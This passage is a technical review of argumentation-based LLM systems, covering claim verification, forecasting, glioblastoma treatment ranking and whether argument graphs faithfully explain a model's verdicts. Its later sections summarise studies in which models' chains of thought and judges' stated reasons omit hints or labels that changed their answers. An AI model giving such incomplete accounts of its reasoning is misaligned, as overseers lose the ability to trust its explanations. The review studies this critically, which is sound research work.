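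The comparison is harder to interpret because ArgRAG prompts the model for a verdict without documents when the model labels every passage irrelevant. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. A Wikipedia copy from 2018 may contain little about many health claims, so this fallback could account for much of ArgRAG's lead over ordinary RAG, which had to use whatever the search returned. It can't explain the lead over the model alone, because the two methods do much the same thing when the fallback is used. The fallback also leaves no evidence in the graph for a user to contest.

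### What a source does and doesn't fix

With ArgRAG, the historian can read the passage behind each argument and check whether the label fits. This is an improvement over an argument that the model wrote from memory. But the search can't find the Spanish index if it isn't in the collection, and several passages repeating the same mistake about Kepler would outweigh one correct passage.

Sources also don't come with reliability scores. ArgRAG gives a clinical trial and a Reddit comment the same starting score of 0.5. When Zhu and colleagues replaced these equal scores with the search program's relevance scores, accuracy fell. This is unsurprising, because the program searches for text that resembles the claim, and a false statement can resemble it closely. They leave better scoring to future work. They also note that a single passage can contain several arguments, some of them contradictory.

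The model's own judgment of a claim may also affect how it labels passages. The claim is part of its input when it labels a passage as supporting or contradicting, so a model that would judge the claim false might label an ambiguous passage as contradicting it. A user can catch this by reading the passage, but she would have to check the discarded passages too.

### Combining arguments from several models

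Forecasting a future event depends heavily on recent information. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, treat each forecast as a claim, such as that an election will take place by a certain date, and let several systems argue about it. They call these systems agents and test three kinds:

- an ordinary ArgLLM, which argues from the model's memory
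- an ArgLLM whose prompt includes summaries of news articles
- an agent that uses the summaries themselves as arguments, after a language model classifies each as supporting the claim, attacking it or neither

In the news-reading ArgLLM, the model still writes the arguments, so a user has to check them against the articles for accuracy. The last kind of agent avoids this problem, as does ArgRAG.

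Each agent builds its own tree, and a program merges the trees from the top down. The program calculates how similar in meaning arguments are when they support the same point or attack the same point. It combines two arguments if they are similar enough and keeps all others separate. The combined argument's base score is either the average or the higher of the two original scores.

The paper gives an example of two trees for the same claim, both with neutral roots. One has a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.2. The other has a supporter at 0.4 and an attacker at 0.7, and two arguments at 0.3 and 0.1 support that attacker. Under DF-QuAD, the claim scores 0.80 in the first tree and 0.29 in the second, so the agents disagree about the verdict.

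The two attackers make similar points, so the program merges them and averages their scores to 0.45. It also merges the two arguments below them into one with a score of 0.2. The two supporters make different points, so both remain. In the merged tree, the claim scores 0.66, which counts as true. Without merging, it would have scored 0.52.

Merging therefore reduces the advantage that DF-QuAD gives to repeated arguments. A point made by two agents now counts once, and different points still count separately. The result depends on how well the program recognises similar arguments. If it merged two different objections because they used similar words, the case against the claim would look weaker than it was.

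### The forecasting results

Gorur and colleagues presented the work at AAMAS in May 2026. They used claims from two forecasting sites, 2,923 from Good Judgment Open and 388 from Metaculus. Each claim had up to five summaries of New York Times and Guardian articles that were published before the question closed. Six models from 2023 and 2024 served as agents.

The next table gives the accuracy of single ArgLLMs with and without news. The averages are calculated from the published results for the six models, two depths and two kinds of root.

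| Evidence | Metaculus | Good Judgment Open |
|---|---|---|
| Model's memory only | 70.7% | 69.2% |
| New York Times summaries | 74.4% | 66.4% |
| Guardian summaries | 74.4% | 68.2% |

News raised accuracy by almost four points on Metaculus and lowered it slightly on Good Judgment Open. Gorur and colleagues conclude that the ArgLLMs with news "consistently outperformed" those without, but their figures don't support this for the larger set of claims. The gain on Metaculus may also be weak evidence of better long-range forecasting, since a question can stay open until shortly before the event, when the news often makes the outcome fairly clear.

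The agent that used summaries directly as arguments reached at best 79% on Metaculus, but only 29% to 49% on Good Judgment Open. Gorur and colleagues blame the summaries, which don't read like arguments and so received very low scores. They left this agent out of the combinations.

In the reported experiments, two agents combined often did better than at least one of their members and sometimes better than both. Averaging the scores of merged arguments usually worked better than taking the higher score. At depth 2, combining agents with different newspapers often reduced accuracy, probably because the models wrote irrelevant arguments in the second layer. Three agents together did better more often, but still didn't always beat the best of the three.

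Some of the published figures for pairs look wrong. One table combines Llama 3 with each of four other models. On Metaculus at depth 1, each of the 24 combined results, across both kinds of root, is identical to the result of a single model. In three cases that model is Gemma 2, which wasn't in the pair. The paper also gives two sets of figures for Llama 3 working alone with the New York Times, 81% and 78% in one place and 79% and 68% in another. Until someone checks the tables, the results for these pairs are weak evidence that merging arguments helps.

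The main results also lack a comparison with a much simpler method, taking the average or median of the models' individual forecasts. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites earlier work in which the median forecast of twelve language models was about as accurate as a human crowd's. If merged arguments are no more accurate than a simple average or median, their advantage has to be the explanation they provide.

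Giving agents different newspapers is a promising part of the design, because two models that read the same articles may only repeat each other. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues that forecasting systems have neglected how evidence is distributed among agents. But neither merging nor using different newspapers protects the system against a false report that appears in both, and Gorur and colleagues leave tests with misleading or biased sources to future work.

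### General rules instead of single cases

In all of these systems, a user's edit still affects only one claim. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, which builds its argument graphs once and uses them for every case. The paper was presented in July 2026 at KR, a conference on knowledge representation. Its example is the treatment of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

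ArgEval starts by listing the possible decisions. A language model reads policy documents, here clinical guidelines, and collects the treatments they mention. It groups specific treatments under general ones, such as two doses of radiotherapy under "radiotherapy", and records which passages discuss each treatment.

It then builds a general graph for each treatment, whose root is the statement that the treatment is suitable. The model reads the relevant passages and writes as many arguments for and against the statement as it finds. It can also follow a template that an expert helped write, with questions such as whether anything in the patient's condition rules the treatment out. The model scores each argument, and the root's score is either neutral or the model's own estimate.

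Each argument has a condition that states which patients it applies to. The model writes the condition in ordinary language, then converts it into a form a program can check. For example, one argument against surgery applies if the tumour involves a brain area with a critical function, or if the patient's Karnofsky score is below 50. The Karnofsky score is a doctor's rating, from 0 to 100, of how well a patient can manage everyday life.

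When a patient arrives, the model reads the case description and extracts the details that the conditions refer to. A program removes every argument whose condition isn't met, along with any arguments below it. DF-QuAD then uses the remaining arguments to score each treatment, and the treatments are ranked by score.

Suppose the graph for surgery has a neutral root and two arguments, with invented scores. One argument supports surgery for everyone and scores 0.8. The other scores 0.9 and opposes surgery only if the tumour is in a critical area. If a patient's tumour is in a less critical part of the frontal lobe, the program removes the opposing argument, and surgery scores 0.90. If the tumour is in the thalamus, deep inside the brain, the program keeps the opposing argument, and surgery scores 0.45.

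The second result depends on the model recognising that the thalamus is a critical area. If it doesn't, the program removes the objection and surgery scores 0.90 for that patient too. A doctor who looked only at the remaining arguments would see a strong case for surgery, so she needs to see the removed ones too.

### The glioblastoma test

Dejl and colleagues picked out the relevant pages of four published guidelines by hand. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, found 179 treatments in those pages. The researchers kept nine that appeared in at least three of the guidelines and weren't combinations of treatments. An oncologist judged the list a useful basis for the test.

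The researchers created the 360 artificial patients by combining four ages, three results of a genetic test on the tumour, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. A language model then turned each combination into a short description. The researchers included sex as a distraction, since it shouldn't affect treatment. An algorithm, whose rules the oncologist had reviewed, labelled every treatment for every patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended, which produced 3,240 labels.

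The tests compared ArgEval with the same language model working alone and with ArgLLMs adapted to several treatments. Both alternatives received the guideline passages with every patient. The tests used two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. ArgEval had eight variants for each model, which differed in depth, the root's base score and whether the model used the expert's template.

The match rate is the share of treatment scores that fit their labels. The ranking score measures how well a method orders the treatments for a patient, with 1 being a perfect order. In the table, "best" and "worst" refer to the match rate, and tokens are in millions.

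| Model and method | Match rate | Ranking score | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b alone | 0.8775 | 0.9578 | 16.95 | 6.59 |
| Best adapted ArgLLM | 0.8676 | 0.9629 | 80.41 | 19.89 |
| Best ArgEval | 0.8485 | 0.9422 | 3.96 | 1.93 |
| Worst ArgEval | 0.4432 | 0.9293 | 1.18 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B alone | 0.8630 | 0.9527 | 17.83 | 5.44 |
| Best adapted ArgLLM | 0.8617 | 0.9735 | 78.95 | 21.73 |
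| Best ArgEval | 0.8818 | 0.9771 | 2.65 | 1.38 |
| Worst ArgEval | 0.6284 | 0.8957 | 2.36 | 1.36 |

ArgEval uses far fewer tokens because it reads the guidelines only when it builds the graphs. For each further patient, it extracts only a few details. Even the ArgEval variant that wrote the most tokens wrote less than half as many as either model working alone. These figures leave out the tokens used to compile the list of treatments, a step all the methods shared.

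Its accuracy is less impressive. Only two of the 16 variants, both with Qwen3-30B, had a higher match rate than the same model alone. The best variant overall used two layers, a neutral root and the expert's template. With gpt-oss-20b, the same settings gave a match rate of 0.7006 and the lowest ranking score in the test, 0.8514. A hospital choosing a variant without labelled patient data couldn't have known which one would work.

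Dejl and colleagues say the results vary widely because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient. They also found that, unlike in claim verification, variants with an estimated root did particularly badly, with an average match rate of 0.66 compared with 0.81 for those with a neutral root. They think this is probably because the model gives a treatment a high score in general even though it is wrong for many patients.

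### How one correction changed other cases

To test global contestation, the researchers chose a variant with moderate results, which used gpt-oss-20b at depth 1 with a neutral root and the expert's template. They then looked at a single patient, for whom the system correctly recommended a lower dose of radiotherapy but wrongly ranked a higher dose and surgery above temozolomide, a suitable drug.

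The graph for the higher dose contained the right objection, that older patients usually do better with the lower one, but four supporting arguments outweighed the two attackers. The researchers slightly raised the attackers' base scores and lowered the supporters'. The graph for surgery also contained the right objections, but the model hadn't applied them to a tumour in the thalamus. The researchers rewrote the descriptions of two details that the model extracts from each case, without changing the graph.

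These changes gave that patient a perfect result and also improved the results for the whole set:

| gpt-oss-20b | Match rate | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| ArgEval before the changes | 0.8009 | 0.9654 |
| ArgEval after the changes | 0.8784 | 0.9775 |
| Model alone | 0.8775 | 0.9578 |

The match rate rose by nearly eight points, or about 251 of the 3,240 labels. This is good evidence that a correction prompted by one case can improve others, which no edit to an ArgLLM's graph could do. Dejl and colleagues point out that the corrected version beat every other method that used gpt-oss-20b. On the match rate, however, it beat the model alone by only about three labels.

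The size of the gain depends partly on how the researchers built the test. They made the edits themselves, with full knowledge of the system and of the correct answer for that patient. They also chose a variant with room to improve and report only this one contest. A doctor without that knowledge might not have found the faulty descriptions, and a contest starting from another patient could have helped less.

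The artificial patients also make a correction spread further than it might in a hospital. Every combination of features appears once, so a third of the patients have a tumour in the thalamus and half are 75 or 85. An error about either group repeats many times. The labels also suit ArgEval, because they come from rules about a few details, and ArgEval decides in much the same way. Real patients have other illnesses and their own preferences, and doctors disagree about them.

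### A generous match rate

The match rate is a looser measure than its name suggests. A "recommended" treatment matches if it scores between 0.5 and 1, a "maybe recommended" one between 0.25 and 0.75, and a "not recommended" one between 0 and 0.5. Dejl and colleagues let the ranges overlap to reflect the uncertainty of medical decisions and to avoid penalising methods for using the scale differently.

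All three ranges meet at 0.5, and the paper doesn't specify whether they include their endpoints. If they do, a system that gave every treatment 0.5 for every patient would match all 3,240 labels but give a doctor no useful information. A neutral root stays at exactly 0.5 when none of its arguments apply to a patient, or when support and attack are equal. Counting endpoints as matches might therefore explain some of the advantage of neutral roots.

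Even if the ranges exclude their endpoints, a tiny change around 0.5 can turn a mismatch into a match. In the contest, the edits brought the score for the higher dose of radiotherapy to just under 0.5, which counted as "not recommended". The paper's illustration rounds that score to 0.5, and a doctor looking at the rounded score would be unlikely to read it as advice against the treatment.

The ranking score, which doesn't depend on these ranges, also rose, from 0.9654 to 0.9775. So the contest improved the order of the treatments, though the gain was smaller than the gain in the match rate. It would help to know how many scores were at or very near 0.5 before and after the edits.

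### Could a better prompt do the same?

Dejl and colleagues call a method globally contestable if its mechanism is faithfully interpretable and if contesting that mechanism in one case can improve the method's performance on others. An ordinary language model doesn't meet this definition, because nobody can see how it reaches its answers.

Yet a correction to an ordinary model can also last. A hospital could add to the model's standing instructions that older patients should usually have the lower dose, or that surgery is unsuitable for tumours in the thalamus, and the model would be given that instruction in every later case. The researchers didn't try this, so their experiment doesn't show whether ArgEval responds better to a correction than a model with revised instructions does.

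The correction to the radiotherapy scores works through DF-QuAD, so anyone who knows a patient's details can calculate its effect. The correction for surgery, a revised instruction to a language model, worked in this test, but no formula guarantees that the model will follow it with the next patient.

ArgEval adds a record of where each correction applies. Every argument has a condition that a program can check, so a hospital could list in advance the patients whose recommendations would change if it edited the graph. If the hospital instead added a line to a prompt, the model's answers about unrelated treatments might change too, and the hospital would only find out by running the cases again.

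### When the correction is wrong

A system that keeps corrections can also keep mistaken ones. The definition of global contestability requires only that a contest can improve later results, so it also allows contests that make them worse.

An edit can be right for one patient and wrong for the rest. In the invented graph for surgery, surgery scores 0.90 for a patient with a frontal tumour. Suppose one such patient also has a severe clotting disorder that makes an operation too dangerous, and the graph has no argument about it. Her doctor adds an objection with a score of 0.9 but forgets to add a condition limiting it to patients with the disorder. The score for surgery correctly drops to 0.45 for her, but it also drops to 0.45 for every other patient with a frontal tumour. In an ArgLLM, the same oversight would have affected only her.

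If the doctor adds the condition, only patients with the disorder lose their recommendation. But the system must then check every case description for the disorder, and it may miss it or find it where it doesn't exist. The more exceptions doctors add, the more the results depend on how accurately the system extracts these details.

Someone therefore has to decide who may change the shared graphs. ArgEval lets people change them but has no procedure for approving changes, and two specialists who disagree about a score would be editing the same number. A hospital could let any doctor override the recommendation for her own patient but send proposed changes to the general graph to a committee, which would first test them on past cases. That review would delay good corrections as well as bad ones.

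Another way to limit the damage is to let a program revise the rules as little as possible. *Learning to contest argumentative claims* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2025) uses a method that learns explicit rules from positive and negative examples. Dejl and colleagues also count this work as a form of global contestation. A user contests the result if the rules wrongly accept or reject something. The program then treats some of the existing rules as open to exceptions and extends them, keeping as much of the rest as it can. One such change would be an exception for parental leave in the lender's rules. In experiments on several sets of tabular data, extending the rules took less computation than relearning them all. The method starts from examples in a table and doesn't need a language model to write or score arguments, whereas ArgEval can start from guidelines in ordinary prose. In both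 systems, a user who wrongly insists on an exception may get it, and it will then apply to everyone who fits the description.

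## Do the arguments show why the model answered as it did?

A user who edits an argument graph changes what the system computes the verdict from. She may not be changing anything that influenced the language model, because the graph doesn't record how the model came up with its arguments and scores. An explanation can be faithful to the verdict, meaning it states what the system computed the verdict from, or faithful to the model, meaning it states what inside the language model produced its outputs. There is a very good case that ArgLLMs' explanations are faithful to the verdict, but a much weaker case that they are faithful to the model.

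### The decision-tree comparison

Freedman and colleagues borrow Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that models simple enough for people to read "provide their own explanations, which are faithful to what the model actually computes". They compare an argument graph to a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. Suppose a bank uses a tree to refuse anyone who has an unpaid debt and earns less than £20,000. An applicant who meets both conditions knows exactly why the bank refused her, because nothing else in the tree could have affected the result.

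The same is true of the graph for the claim about Kepler. Anyone with the base scores and the formula can recompute the claim's strength, and nothing outside the graph can alter that strength. The historian can delete the attacking argument and calculate what the verdict would have been. An auditor could repeat the calculation years later, even if the language model no longer existed.

A chain of thought offers no such guarantee, because the model could still answer "false" after a passage that argues for "true".

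Another way to get this guarantee is to have a model translate a question into a computer program, which ordinary software then runs. Young (2026) says in *Lie to Me* that this method, from Lyu and colleagues, is verifiably faithful but doesn't extend to open-ended questions that nobody can translate into code. The claim about milk and coughs raises such a question, and an ArgLLM can handle it.

The comparison with a decision tree is weaker for the inputs. A bank's tree uses facts about the applicant that someone can check against payslips and credit records. An ArgLLM's formula uses scores that a language model generates for the case, with no such records to check them against. It is more like a tree whose only input is a language model's rating of the applicant's reliability. That tree would also faithfully show how it computed the decision, but a rejected applicant would learn very little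 from it.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines faithful reasoning as an explanation that accurately reflects the process behind a model's prediction. By this definition, the graph faithfully explains the last step of the ArgLLM as a whole, where the formula turns scores into a verdict. It doesn't faithfully explain the language model inside the ArgLLM, because it contains only that model's outputs, not the process that produced them.

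Freedman and colleagues use both standards. Their introduction criticises language models for being unable to explain their outputs in a way that reflects their "reasoning" and knowledge. By that standard, an explanation must be faithful to the model. After the experiments, they claim only that the arguments and the formula faithfully determine the decision. The method guarantees only this narrower property, which *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* calls "procedural faithfulness".

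### What the graph leaves out

The graph may not show the model's reasons, because ArgLLMs prompt the model to write both a supporting and an attacking argument, whatever it would answer if asked directly. Mixtral's attack on the Kepler claim is therefore not evidence that Mixtral doubted it. The model writes the arguments on request, though *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* describes ArgLLMs as building their graphs from reasoning traces, which makes the arguments sound like a record of the model's thinking.

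The graph's verdict can also differ from the model's direct answer. On the 500 medical claims, GPT-4o was 11 points less accurate when the verdict came from the arguments alone than when it answered directly, so the two must have differed on at least about 55 claims. The graph can't explain GPT-4o's direct answers to those claims, because it leads to the opposite answers.

The scores come with no reasons. In the version that *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* uses, the scoring prompt includes an instruction to reply "without any additional text or explanation". In the trained scorer, a small network converts the language model's internal representation of the argument into a number, so there is no written reply.

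Freedman and colleagues don't claim to know how models score arguments. They describe their study as partly a test of whether this ability is "emergent", since they think it unlikely that training included many examples of the task. They also criticise an earlier method, by Tafjord and colleagues, for relying on an opaque model to check whether an answer follows from its reasoning. ArgLLMs replace that check with a formula, but an equally opaque model supplies the formula's inputs.

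*ARGORA* (2026), another system that combines language models with argument graphs, makes the scores somewhat more informative. It prompts the model to rate a statement's relevance, supporting evidence and quality of reasoning separately. A user could then see whether a low score came from irrelevance or poor evidence, but not why the model rated the evidence at 0.4 rather than 0.7.

With an estimated root, the largest influence on the verdict may be another unexplained number, the model's confidence in the claim.

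### Better verdicts from worse scores

If a score describes an argument's quality, a stronger argument should get a higher score, and rewording an argument shouldn't change its score much. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* reports tests of both. For the ranking test, GPT-5 wrote sets of four arguments in descending order of quality, and the researchers kept only the sets that Claude Sonnet 4.5 put in that order twice. For the rewording test, GPT-5 wrote three paraphrases of each argument.

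The table shows results for arguments written by Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, with a scorer trained on arguments from GPT-5. Accuracy is measured on 750 claims, split almost equally between true, false and uncertain, so guessing would give about 0.33. Ranking agreement is 1 when the scores put arguments in exactly the expected order and 0 when the scores are unrelated to that order.

| Source of the scores | Accuracy | Ranking agreement | Variance between paraphrases |
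|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every argument | 0.555 | – | – |
| The model states a percentage | 0.585 | 0.878 | 0.013 |
| Scorer trained on verdicts | 0.677 | 0.709 | 0.008 |
| Scorer also trained on rankings and paraphrases | 0.584 | 0.921 | 0.006 |

Training on verdicts raised accuracy by nine points but made the scores worse at ranking arguments. The researchers suggest that noise in the artificial rankings may partly explain the worse ranking. Still, one would expect both changes if the scorer had partly learned to recognise true claims instead of judging arguments.

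Adding the other two training goals improved the ranking but removed the gain in accuracy. This trade-off didn't appear on 1,746 claims from real fact-checks, where the scorer with all three goals was slightly more accurate than the one trained on verdicts alone. Training on Qwen's arguments instead of GPT-5's also produced a scorer that ranked arguments well without losing accuracy, although its accuracy on the balanced set was only 0.590.

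The first row of the table shows that giving every argument the same score was only three points less accurate than using the model's percentages, and on the real fact-checks the two were almost equally accurate. When all the scores are equal, only the number of arguments on each side matters. Counting the arguments was therefore enough to get most of the untrained system's accuracy in these tests, although a reader would look for the reasons in the arguments' content.

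Wording also affects the scores. A variance of 0.013 between paraphrases of one argument means a typical spread of about 11 percentage points, which is close to the 15-point lead that support had over attack in the Kepler example.

### The graph as a barrister's brief

A defender of ArgLLMs can reply that users don't need to know what happened inside the model. A judge can assess a barrister's brief by checking whether the evidence is good and the conclusion follows, without knowing whether the barrister believes it or why she chose those points. Similarly, if the historian finds a Spanish index that lists Kepler, the argument about missing records fails, whatever caused the model to write it.

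This is a good reply when readers can check the arguments and know enough to judge them. It works especially well for ArgRAG, because readers can judge a retrieved passage without knowing how the language model works.

It is less convincing when the graph omits something important. In court, an opposing barrister has every reason to look for what the brief left out, but in an ArgLLM the same model writes both sides. In the original experiments, it also wrote only one argument per side. Suppose Mixtral had learned accurate information about the Spanish index during training but wrote about missing records instead. A historian with her own copy of the index could correct the graph, but a student without one would not know that anything was missing.

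The comparison with barristers also fails for the scores. A judge decides how much a barrister's arguments count, and usually has to give reasons. In an ArgLLM, the language model both makes the arguments and scores them, and it gives no reasons for the scores. A user may agree that many traditional remedies don't work and still have no idea what score that argument deserves. To trust the score, she needs some assurance that it was based on the argument's merits.

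Models may not judge arguments reliably. In their error analysis, Ajjour and colleagues found that one Mistral model favoured positive or high labels in almost all of their tasks, and that models struggled to detect fallacies and to score how reasonable an argument was. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models strong and weak arguments for and against a position, and concluded that they couldn't accurately assess argument strength. That study measured how much the models supported the position after reading the arguments, which is a less direct test than asking them to score the arguments.

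In a one-layer graph, a bias that added ten points to every argument's score would cancel out, because DF-QuAD uses only the difference between the two sides. A bias towards whichever side agrees with the claim would alter that difference and could change the verdict. Someone who could check the arguments might notice that the scores looked wrong, but a patient reading about an unfamiliar drug would probably have to trust both the arguments and the scores.

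### Chains of thought that omit the cause

Freedman and colleagues developed ArgLLMs partly because of evidence that a model's written reasoning can leave out what changed its answer. They cite 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues. As Young summarises it, those researchers added misleading cues to prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention them.

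In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and gave them to two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its chain of thought only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation was not a sign that the model had disclosed the hint. Training that rewarded correct answers improved acknowledgement only modestly before the gains levelled off.

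Dejl and colleagues cite this study as evidence that chains of thought can be unfaithful. They also cite Barez and colleagues (2025) for the conclusion that chains of thought are insufficient for faithful interpretability.

Young repeated the hint experiment in March 2026 with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the model's chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence.

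| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The remaining hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list. It involved no text and rarely changed an answer, so the table leaves it out. Across the other five, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 answers that a hint influenced. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models didn't consistently acknowledge hints more often.

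These percentages depend heavily on the method. Classifying the same answers differently raised the overall rate to 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice its rate in Chen and colleagues' study. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model explain the gap. Both studies found many chains of thought that omitted a cause of the answer, but neither supports a single figure for how often chains of thought are faithful.

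Young also searched for keywords related to the hints. They appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. He interprets this as models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer will often miss the hints' influence.

An unfaithful chain of thought can still be useful. Young notes Baker and colleagues' argument that reading the chain may reveal a lot about a model's behaviour even if it doesn't match the model's internal process exactly.

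ArgLLMs fix part of the problem. When a model writes a chain of thought, a hint can change its answer without affecting any of the written steps. In an ArgLLM, a hint can affect the verdict only by changing an argument, a score or the root's starting confidence, all of which are visible in the graph. But readers can't tell from a changed score what caused the change.

### Labels that change a judge's mind

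The closest evidence on scores comes from studies of language models that judge other texts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two answers and give a short reason. The researchers attached false labels to the answers, such as "written in 1950" and "written in 2025", then swapped the labels without changing the answers. A judge that relied only on the answers' quality would have made the same choice both times.

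Swapping the dates often changed the choice. On explanations of factual questions, GPT-4o picked the first answer 30 percentage points more often when that answer had the newer date, but its reasons never included the date. On creative writing, the effect was 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku, and its reasons never included the date either. The judges also tended to choose texts labelled as human over texts labelled as a language model's, and at most about 2% of their reasons referred to these labels.

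Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the dates more often, in 46% and 57% of their reasons on the factual questions. The dates still strongly influenced both models, and the models almost never mentioned them when judging creative writing. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which labels shifted the verdicts but the reasons never mentioned the labels.

These results make it plausible that ArgLLM scores are biased, but they don't show it, because the judges in these studies chose between two texts rather than scoring one argument at a time, as an ArgLLM does. Any bias may be harder to spot in an ArgLLM, because the judges at least gave a reason that researchers could examine.

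### A hint test for argument graphs

Nobody appears to have published a hint test of an ArgLLM's arguments and scores, or a criticism of ArgLLMs on this point. Dejl and colleagues' comparison of methods simply lists faithful explanations as a property of ArgLLMs, ArgRAG and their own system, which is correct if "faithful" means faithful to the verdict.

A test could adapt the designs that researchers have used for chains of thought:

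1. Run the ArgLLM several times on each of a few hundred claims without a hint, to measure how much the scores vary by chance.
2. Run it again with a sentence in every prompt stating that a well-known professor thinks the claim is false. Use a neutral sentence of similar length as a control, and repeat the test with a professor who thinks the claim is true.
3. Keep the arguments from the runs without hints, and add the hint only to the prompts that ask for scores. Any change beyond chance must then come from the scoring.
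4. Count the verdicts that switch to match the hint, and check how many of those graphs contain an argument that mentions the professor's opinion.

Suppose a neutral claim has a supporting argument scored 0.7 and an attacking argument scored 0.6. The claim's strength is 0.55, so the verdict is true. With the hint added, the same two arguments score 0.6 and 0.7, the claim's strength falls to 0.45 and the verdict becomes false. The graph would explain this verdict correctly, since the attack is stronger by 0.1, but it would not mention the professor. With an estimated root, the hint could also make the verdict false without changing either argument's original score. If it lowered the root from 0.5 to 0.4, the claim's strength would be 0.46.

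If the scores barely moved in such a test, that would be good evidence that they depend on the arguments. If the scores moved and the model also wrote an argument about expert opinion, a user could challenge that argument, as the graph is meant to allow. A large shift with no such argument would be worrying. The shift itself might be reasonable, since a professor's view is some evidence about a claim, but the user would have no chance to dispute it.

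Even a reassuring result would apply only to the hints the researchers planted. A model's scores might still depend on how often a claim appeared in its training data, or on an untested feature of the wording.

### Would the model weigh the arguments the same way?

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* tests how closely language models' rankings of arguments by strength match those of QuAD, the formal rule that preceded DF-QuAD. The researchers took debates with known attack and support links from the play *Twelve Angry Men* and the online collection DebatePedia. They removed the links and gave four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, only the arguments in order. The models then ranked the arguments.

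With plain instructions, the average correlation between the models' rankings and QuAD's was 0.11 on both sets of debates, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Worked examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46 on DebatePedia and 0.35 on the play. The models matched QuAD better on shorter debates and, with plain instructions, on the shortest arguments. When the researchers changed the order of the arguments but kept the links between them, Llama's best DebatePedia result dropped from 0.45 to 0.34, although QuAD's ranking doesn't depend on the order.

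If this weak agreement carries over to ArgLLMs, the DF-QuAD formula doesn't describe how the model would combine the arguments. The decision would come from applying the formula to material the model supplied. That is compatible with everything Freedman and colleagues prove about contestability, but it counts against presenting the graph as the model's reasoning.

The study can't answer the question because there are other explanations for the low correlations. The models had to work out which arguments attacked or supported which, and they often got this wrong. The researchers also gave every argument a base score of 0.5, so QuAD's rankings didn't take the arguments' content into account. A poor argument with no attackers could rank above a good one with several. A model that ranked the good argument higher would lower the correlation, even though most people would agree with the model's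 ranking. ArgLLM graphs also include the links explicitly and are usually much smaller than the play's graphs, which had up to 39 arguments.

A more direct test would be to give a language model its own finished graph without the scores, ask for a verdict, and compare that verdict with DF-QuAD's. If the two often disagreed, that would confirm that the formula weighs the arguments differently from the model. If they often agreed, the graph would be a useful guide to what the model would conclude from those arguments, but that wouldn't show that the model reached its conclusion in the same way.

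## Do people find and correct the errors?

The formula accepts any edit a user makes, so the result of a contest depends on her judgement. She has to correctly identify a bad argument and change its score by a suitable amount. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether people can do this with an ArgLLM. Freedman and colleagues left such tests to future work. The closest study on Imperial College London's list of publications is the pilot in which legal experts reviewed explanations but didn't edit them.

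Choosing how much to change a base score is hard because a small difference can reverse the verdict. In the two-layer graph about milk and coughs, with a neutral root, two users might agree that missing studies are weak evidence against a household remedy. One might lower that argument's base score from 0.7 to 0.5 and the other to 0.4. The claim's final score would then be 0.48 for the first user and 0.52 for the second, so they would get opposite verdicts despite holding the same opinion.

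Users can also reverse correct verdicts. In the main experiment, ArgLLMs with an estimated root and one layer were right about 67% of the time on average. Out of 100 such verdicts, a user who reversed half of the 33 wrong ones and a quarter of the 67 right ones would fix about 16 errors and introduce about 17, so the verdicts would be no more accurate than before. GPT-4o reached 83% on medical claims. At that accuracy, a user who reversed half of the wrong verdicts would cancel the gain by also reversing about one in ten of the correct ones. A study that gave people only wrong verdicts to correct would not detect these new errors.

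### When the arguments and the forecast disagree

In *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) tested something close to the first step, noticing that a conclusion doesn't fit its arguments. In their system, a forecaster votes on arguments for and against a future event. Each argument she votes for or against gets a base score of 0.5. If she disagrees with an argument, the system assumes she believes the opposite, so a supporting argument she rejects counts as an attack. DF-QuAD then computes the event's strength. Her forecast is coherent if it is above a chosen threshold when the strength is above 0.5, and below the threshold when the strength is below 0.5.

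Suppose a forecaster rejects the only argument that a tennis player will win and accepts the only argument that she will lose. Both votes count as attacks of 0.5, which combine to 0.75 and lower the event's score from a neutral 0.5 to 0.125. If the forecaster still gives the player an 85% chance of winning, the forecast is incoherent.

In June 2024, 169 visitors to a festival in London used the system to forecast three events. The table compares their average forecasts with outside estimates from betting odds or the forecasting site Metaculus. These estimates also served as the threshold for coherence.

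| Event | Outside estimate | All forecasts | Coherent forecasts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| England wins Euro 2024 | 20% | 38% (83 people) | 35% (27 people) |
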